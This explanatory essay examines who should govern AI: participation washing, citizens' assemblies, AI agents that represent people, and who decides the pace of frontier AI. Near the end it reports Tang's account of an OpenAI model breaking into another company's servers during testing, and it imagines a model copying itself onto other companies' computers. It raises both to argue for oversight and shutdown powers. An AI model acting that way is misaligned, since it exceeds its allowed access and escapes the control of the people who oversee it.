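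Critics call it participation washing when an organisation invites people to take part mainly to look democratic. Suppose an airline asked its passengers to vote on the meals and then told a safety regulator that passengers had a say in how it ran its planes. The claim would be misleading even if the vote was fair and the meals improved. AI companies have an incentive to do something similar. According to Tech Policy Press, one aim of the forum that six companies held in 2025 was to help them "build trust and legitimacy with users".

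OpenAI itself raised the danger of participation washing when it launched its grants, but said such experiments are "stepping stones" that should complement government regulation, not replace it. BIT, a consultancy that helped run Meta's forums, argues that AI risks causing harm if the public has no say in how companies create it, and that the forums produced recommendations specific enough to act on. The Anthropic experiment gives this argument some support. Members of the public asked for more attention to disabled people, and the model trained on the public's principles was less biased against that group.

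Limited public input is better than none if the public would otherwise have no say. It could be worse than none if a legislature held off acting because it thought the companies had already consulted everyone. There isn't good evidence that this has happened, but a company that advertises which decisions the public influenced could do a lot to allay the suspicion by also stating which ones the public didn't influence.

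### Making legitimacy a legal requirement

Abiri would not leave this to the companies. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that regulators should pursue legitimacy as a separate aim alongside safety, because people can reject a system that works well if they don't think its makers have the right to set its rules. By legitimacy he means perceived legitimacy. He proposes three principles:

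- **Integration.** Important rules for AI should come from institutions that people already accept as rule-makers, such as parliaments, regulators or professional bodies.
- **Familiarity.** People should be able to find the rules, understand them and see what has changed, in the forms of public explanation they are used to.
- **Contestation.** Someone affected by a decision should be able to challenge it, get an impartial review by a published deadline, and receive a remedy if the decision was wrong.

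The first principle could lead to what Abiri calls public constitutional AI. A public body would adopt the principles for a model and publish its reasons. If a citizens' assembly had discussed the principles first, the body would have to adopt the assembly's proposals or justify departing from them. Auditors could compare the model's instructions with the published principles. For a model used worldwide, countries could add their own rules to a shared set.

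A duty to adopt the public's recommendations or justify rejecting them would make it much easier to see which ones are adopted. It wouldn't guarantee that any are, since an official can write a plausible reason for rejecting almost anything. But a court or a newspaper can examine a written reason more easily than a rejection with no explanation.

A regulator that aims to make people believe rules are legitimate could succeed while helping to make bad rules popular, which was Beetham's objection to treating legitimacy as a matter of belief. Abiri cites research in China which found that merely putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. He recognises the risk and warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations hold "ceremonies of consultation without voice". His proposals are easier to defend as ways to give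 people real power to object, with greater belief in the rules' legitimacy as a possible benefit.

Abiri's main example of what a company can achieve by itself is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The Board works rather like a court and publishes reasoned decisions. Meta doesn't have to follow its policy advice but must follow its rulings on particular posts, which gives the Board more power in those cases than any of the public forums has.

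Abiri credits the Board with making Meta's decisions less arbitrary and more open. But he argues that it can justify only the way Meta uses its power over speech, not Meta's right to have that power. He also cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who found that the Board's reliance on Meta can limit its independence, its access to data and the effect of its decisions.

A recent case shows both problems. In November 2025, the Oversight Board agreed to advise Meta on its plan to expand community notes beyond the United States. These notes let users add context to misleading posts. Meta asked what it should consider when deciding whether to leave any countries out, but did not ask whether the expansion was a good idea. The Board replied that its advice had to be conditional, because nobody could answer the questions conclusively without more testing and detailed data on how the system worked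 in practice.

### AI agents that stand in for people

Consulting people is slow, and a company may not want to show them its secrets, so some researchers have tried using AI agents to represent the public. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that each represent one person, though an agent could also represent a community or a political viewpoint. The work comes mostly from Google DeepMind.

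The agent first interviews the person about the issue. It then joins a text discussion with other people's agents, where each agent sends one message per round under an alias. After each round, another AI program drafts a policy and revises it based on what the agents said. In early tests, the researchers used invented people. They drew characteristics such as age, gender and occupation from American population figures and had a language model write a matching life story. They didn't intend the characters' behavior to accurately predict what real people would do.

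When the agents discussed general principles, they agreed with one another almost immediately. The researchers therefore gave them something to fight over, a budget to divide between four priorities. They measured each person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Suppose a woman wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

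In nearly 6,000 of these discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their demands in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's model rather than one of four competing models. A public body that used this system would have to stop people from gaining influence by writing pushier instructions or choosing a better model. In the next experiment, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about that kind of manipulation.

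In that experiment, 746 Americans from an opt-in panel each tried three ways of setting a budget and rated them from 1 to 10. Joining a discussion with four AI agents scored 7.6 on average, sending an agent to take part in their place scored 6.9, and being interviewed by a single AI program that then wrote the policy alone scored 6.1.

The researchers report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single program and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from questionnaires people filled in after each process. When people compared all three at the end, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap. None of the processes included a discussion with other people. When the researchers asked participants to imagine one, they split evenly on whether they would prefer it to sending an agent.

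The researchers checked accuracy by asking people whether their agents had represented them well. People generally said that the agents had, and that they hadn't said anything the person wouldn't have said. But these answers explained almost none of people's preference for taking part themselves. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

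Hypothetical consent falls short of actual consent for much the same reason that a prediction can't replace an election. Even if a government could predict every citizen's vote perfectly, it couldn't cancel the election and announce the winner, because the voters would not have chosen anyone. They would also have lost the chance to change their minds, spoil their ballots or stand for office themselves.

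Participation can also change the opinion the agent is supposed to represent. In the experiment, people's own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when they sent an agent. The difference is small, but the discussions were short and the other speakers were machines. A citizen who spends four days at an assembly may also decide that the organisers have asked the wrong question, which an agent told to divide a budget probably won't do.

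An agent that a person has briefed is different, however, from a character that a language model has invented. Someone who chooses an agent, tells it what to say and can dismiss it is taking part to some extent, as a client does through a lawyer. Nobody takes part through an invented character, even one that closely matches the census. A company might use such characters to inform a decision, by finding objections to a draft before it asks real people, but if it cited their approval to justify the decision, it would be claiming the support of people who don't exist.

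Anthis and colleagues recommend using AI agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. They suggest that agents would be especially useful for discussing confidential information that a company or government can't share with the public. But people would also have the least control over their agents in those discussions. A lawyer who negotiates in secret can normally tell the client the terms before the client signs, but an agent that had seen a company's secret safety tests might have to approve a policy on someone's behalf without being able to explain why.

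## Who should decide how fast frontier AI is built and released?

AI companies have mostly asked the public how their models should behave, not how quickly to build more powerful ones. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, according to Landemore and Audrey Tang, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to support an international slowdown.

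President Trump refused. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that he also threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow down. At the end of the month, the companies' leaders signed a voluntary White House accord that lets them meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The next morning, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, revealed that it was investigating several of the companies.

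Austin thinks this leaves the administration free to approve the cooperation it likes and punish the rest. No law or public vote created this arrangement. In practice, each company chooses its own pace, and the president can make it risky for them to agree on a slower one.

### What did the November elections authorise?

Congress could decide this by law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as "too powerful for humans to control", and pausing advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei now wants legislation too, and sets out principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). AI safety experts warn that his plan would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

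Support for restraint crosses party lines. In *Hit the brakes*, Stan (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both called for stronger oversight at the same event in September. Trade unions, Christian organisations and the campaign group Pause AI have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but the news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

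The elections gave the new Congress authority to legislate on AI, but they don't show that voters want any particular law. Suppose five people choose between two parties, and each votes for the party they agree with on most of three issues. Party A wants faster AI development and Party B wants it slower.

| Voter | Prefers on AI | Prefers on taxes | Prefers on hospitals | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
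| Ann | A | A | B | A |
| Ben | A | B | A | A |
| Cara | B | A | A | A |
| Dev | B | B | B | B |
| Eve | B | B | B | B |

In an election with five voters, Party A can win by three votes to two even though three voters prefer Party B's policy on AI, three prefer its policy on taxes, and three prefer its policy on hospitals. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisey Ostrogorski, who wrote about political parties around 1900. Real elections rarely produce a result this extreme, but winners still can't cite their victory as proof that voters support each of their policies. Trump's victory in 2024 gave him the power to veto an AI bill, but it didn't show that voters wanted an AI race.

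A referendum would let people vote on AI separately from issues such as taxes and hospitals. However, the United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and a yes-or-no vote on a ban would not let voters choose safety standards, which many of them prefer.

The better argument for leaving the decision to Congress is that its members can question witnesses, bargain over details and publish a bill before voting on it, and that voters can vote them out afterwards. People in other countries, who can't vote in those elections, would have less reason to accept the resulting law.

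### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, gives the public an explicit role. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon signed it. The statement doesn't define buy-in, so anyone who wanted to lift the ban would have to decide how to measure it, how much is enough and which population to measure.

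A poll would be the cheapest measure, but it would show only support, which people can give without thinking about the consequences. A vote would carry more authority. Either way, the threshold should probably be well above 50%, because lifting the ban could be irreversible. People who regretted building a superintelligence might be unable to switch it off, whereas a country can leave a trade agreement it regrets joining. A demanding version would require two-thirds majorities in two votes a year apart, so that a brief wave of enthusiasm wouldn't be enough.

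The result could depend on which population votes. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, and their respondents had the weakest preference for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment. A worldwide vote might therefore lift the ban sooner than a vote in Britain, Germany and the United States. Requiring a majority in every country would protect people who wanted to wait, but it would give every country a veto, including countries whose governments don't allow free votes.

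Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it simply proposed requiring adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. That is a fair defence of the scientific condition, but it doesn't explain how to measure buy-in. Bengio said the public should have a much stronger say in decisions about its future, which explains why the statement requires public buy-in but not how much would be enough. Supporters could reasonably answer that a short statement only has to assign the burden of proof, and that legislators can work out the rest.

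Critics can also ask why lifting the ban needs public buy-in when imposing it apparently doesn't. The obvious reply is that people who want to expose everyone to a new danger need more permission than people who want to leave things as they are. This reply is weaker for someone with a fatal disease that a superintelligence might cure, because waiting is dangerous for them too.

Public buy-in would add little if people deferred to scientists. It would matter most if scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable but the public still didn't want it, perhaps because people valued their work or disliked depending on machines they couldn't understand.

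### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

Eleven days after Amodei's essay, Landemore and Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed that a global citizens' assembly should help set the pace. They argue that AI companies can't simply agree to slow down, because American companies are racing one another and the United States is racing China. Companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so ending that race would remove their excuse.

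Landemore and Tang think such a race is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will take the hare.

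Some made-up numbers show why it matters which game the two countries are playing. Each number represents how good the outcome would be for one country.

| This country's choice | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down, in either game | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average. In the stag hunt, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so slowing down is better if p is more than two thirds. A country that thought its rival only 60% likely to slow down would race, even though both would be better off slowing down together. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p however likely the rival is to slow down.

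Reassurance can therefore end a race that is a stag hunt by raising p, without a world government to force anyone. It can't end a race in which a country values being ahead more than shared safety, as Trump's remark suggests he does. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the country in front. If they are right, Trump has overestimated what winning is worth. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the technology is, and experts disagree about that.

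Slowing down also gets harder as more companies join the race. If six rivals each had an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement to slow down, the chance that all six would keep it would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If a single cheat could ruin the agreement, that chance would be too low for a cautious company to slow down.

Landemore and Tang say reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, which would help with verification. But the labs engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds for them to apply, so a rival government has little reason to believe the results. Landemore and Tang argue that a citizens' assembly would be more credible if it reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of both labs and governments.

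The most useful job for the assembly seems to be choosing the risk thresholds and hearing publicly from the evaluators whether each company has stayed below them. The labs would then no longer set their own limits, and members wouldn't have to do the evaluators' work. Forty or a hundred ordinary people couldn't, for example, detect a secret training run.

### How a global assembly might work

The two had already argued for choosing citizens by lottery in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with Andrew Sorota. A global lottery is difficult because no list covers everyone in the world. The organisers of a 100-member climate assembly in 2021 instead picked places at random, weighted by population, and asked local organisations to recruit people nearby. If seats were allocated in proportion to national populations, an assembly that size would have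 about 17 Chinese members and four Americans.

In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a process with three stages:

1. **Consultation by chatbot.** AI companies would use their products to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do. Within months, AI models would draft a short statement from the answers, showing where regions disagreed.
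2. **Online discussion.** People would discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and could correct or replace its recommendations.
3. **Assemblies.** Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would convene it.

Landemore would prefer to start with in-person assemblies but fears there isn't time. She concedes that the chatbot stage would have limited legitimacy, because users may not be representative of humanity and the models have their own biases. She replies that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them rather than discarding them. That comparison is less reassuring if an early mistake about AI can't be corrected.

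The chatbot stage would also depend on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that Landemore and Tang requested a month later. The United Nations is a more plausible organiser, although its members are governments.

Landemore compares the force of the final text to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court would enforce it, but campaigners could cite it, and governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. Other governments and companies would have to impose those penalties, and they might decide against it because they needed the chips or the customers.

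### Objections

Speed is probably the most serious practical problem. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it came into force in 1976. Landemore expects a similar text on AI to gain influence over decades, but the economists and AI researchers whose statement prompted her essay warned that AI could become radically more powerful within a decade. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* replies that panels chosen by lottery can reconvene quickly. A standing panel whose members had already studied AI could meet within days, though it would have less time to check what the organisers told it.

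SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records Tang saying on Japanese television that checks on AI must be thoroughly open and verifiable. But publishing exactly how a model helped testers design a virus could help a terrorist do the same. An assembly could often manage with less detail. For example, members could learn that three independent teams had each found a model dangerous without learning which instructions the teams had typed.

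Others doubt that ordinary people know enough to decide. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues in response that experts should say what is possible and the public should say what is desirable. Those roles are harder to keep separate when experts disagree, as they do about frontier AI. A legislature has the same problem, but it can hire staff to study the evidence for years.

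Tang's favourite precedent suggests that enforcement needs governments. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), she compares voluntary pledges by AI companies to early efforts to protect the ozone layer. Investors made companies switch refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, set a date for phasing out the old ones. An assembly could recommend a similar treaty and embarrass governments that refused it, but governments would have to sign it.

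China could also prevent the assembly from reassuring anyone. Its government could stop local organisations from recruiting members, or punish members who criticised it. Washington would learn nothing about Beijing's intentions from an assembly without Chinese members, but American politicians might see one with 17 as a way for Beijing to influence American policy. Landemore and Tang can reply that neither government wants to slow down first, so both have a use for a neutral witness. Although that gives China a reason to take part, it doesn't give the government a reason to let its citizens speak freely.

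Some of these objections apply less to a narrower slowdown, such as the one Tang favors. She compares AI tools to vehicles, from bicycles to rockets. She says that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, while computing power should move away from systems that nobody understands. Governments might find it easier to agree on a limit for a few "rockets" than on the pace of a whole industry, although someone would still have to decide which systems count as rockets.

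### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to include public deliberation in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which cannot make binding rules. The campaign wants to connect community assemblies around the world to a global deliberation. In July 2026 it launched a white paper and held events in Geneva, and later that month it published recommendations for the next dialogue. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

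Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, is running the campaign for now. In a 2024 report with the ISWE Foundation, it set out five options for involving citizens worldwide:

- a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly on AI
- a series of local discussions around the world
- an online process that uses technology to gather and combine many people's views
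- discussion of AI within assemblies that are already meeting on other subjects.

The independent assembly is closest to Landemore and Tang's proposal and would probably be the easiest to keep free of government control. Local discussions could include far more people, but someone would have to combine hundreds of different conclusions, and that person would have a lot of power. A review of summits would be more modest but might have more influence, because ministers would already be there and would have something specific to respond to.

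Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that debates about AI and democracy focus too much on selecting people by lottery and on deliberation, and too little on lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Unions, churches and parties can press a government for years, whereas a citizens' assembly disbands when its work is done. The coalition behind the Pro-Human declaration is a good example of a lasting public, although its organisations speak only for their members.

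### Legislatures, regulators and companies

Landemore argues on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026) that decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not be left "solely" to elected officials, technical experts and companies, wording that still allows all three a role.

Only an elected legislature can make rules that bind every company in the country and pay to enforce them. It can also weigh AI against other things people want. Its main weaknesses are that it may be slow and that lobbyists can influence it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that a company can avoid strict rules by moving its work to another country, which is called jurisdictional arbitrage. A legislature as powerful as the US Congress can limit this by controlling access to its market or to advanced chips, but a small country's parliament can't do much.

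Expert regulators could inspect secret models and decide within weeks. Most people are content for officials to approve new medicines without a vote on each one. But DemocracyNext points out that the necessary expertise is concentrated in a few private companies. A regulator might therefore have to recruit from the companies it supervises, and its staff might hope to return to them. Regulators also need someone else to tell them how much risk to allow.

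Companies know their models best and can stop work immediately. Their customers can influence them, and Tang suggests that people use small models for everyday tasks instead of relying on a single all-powerful one. But people who switch to small models can still be harmed by what others do with the powerful one.

Competition also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, grants that the race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's stake in the race is a reason not to let him set the limit, though it doesn't make his warning false.

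OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They say it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it, and that nobody would supervise the AI companies' version. Congress could create an agency to do so.

### Four decisions, four bodies

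Choosing between these bodies is easier once the decisions are separated. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* distinguishes setting values, diagnosing technical problems, responding to emergencies and reviewing what institutions did. A similar division works for decisions about the pace of frontier AI.

An elected legislature should decide how much risk is tolerable and write the limit into law, after hearing from experts and a citizens' assembly. Altman has said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. He may be right, but that is a judgement about other people's lives, and nobody elected him to make it. Where possible, the limit should include a number, not just a word such as "severe". A one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 800,000 deaths on average. Much of that risk would fall on people abroad,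 so the legislature should also hear from a global assembly if there is one. The assembly's members would have time to think about such questions and would hardly need secret details of a particular model.

An independent regulator should decide whether a company can release a particular model, by testing the model against the legal limit, and should be able to say no. An assembly would be too slow, and a public vote would require people to judge evidence they couldn't safely see. The company shouldn't make the final decision, because it loses money by waiting. The regulator's powers must also begin well before release. According to Tang, an OpenAI model broke into another company's servers while still being tested, so a licence that covered only public release would have come too late.

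If engineers discover that a model is copying itself onto other companies' computers, they should shut it down without asking anyone, and the regulator should be able to order the shutdown if they hesitate. The legislature should set limits on these emergency powers in advance, and an assembly could help by considering what people would accept in a crisis. One sensible limit would be for emergency orders to expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the legislature renewed them. The rules should also cover emergencies in which officials want to go faster. For example, a president might claim that China was about to overtake the United States and order a company to skip its safety tests. That order would need at least as much scrutiny as a shutdown.

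**Did the institutions act properly?** Courts should decide whether a company or regulator broke the law. But many failures are legal, such as when an official ignores an obvious warning without breaking any rules. An independent inquiry with the power to demand documents could establish what happened, and a citizens' assembly could then judge whether the people in charge had respected the public's priorities. The assembly should have new members, because people who helped set the limits might be reluctant to admit the limits were wrong. The assembly should also be able to criticise the legislature, which would otherwise be investigating itself.
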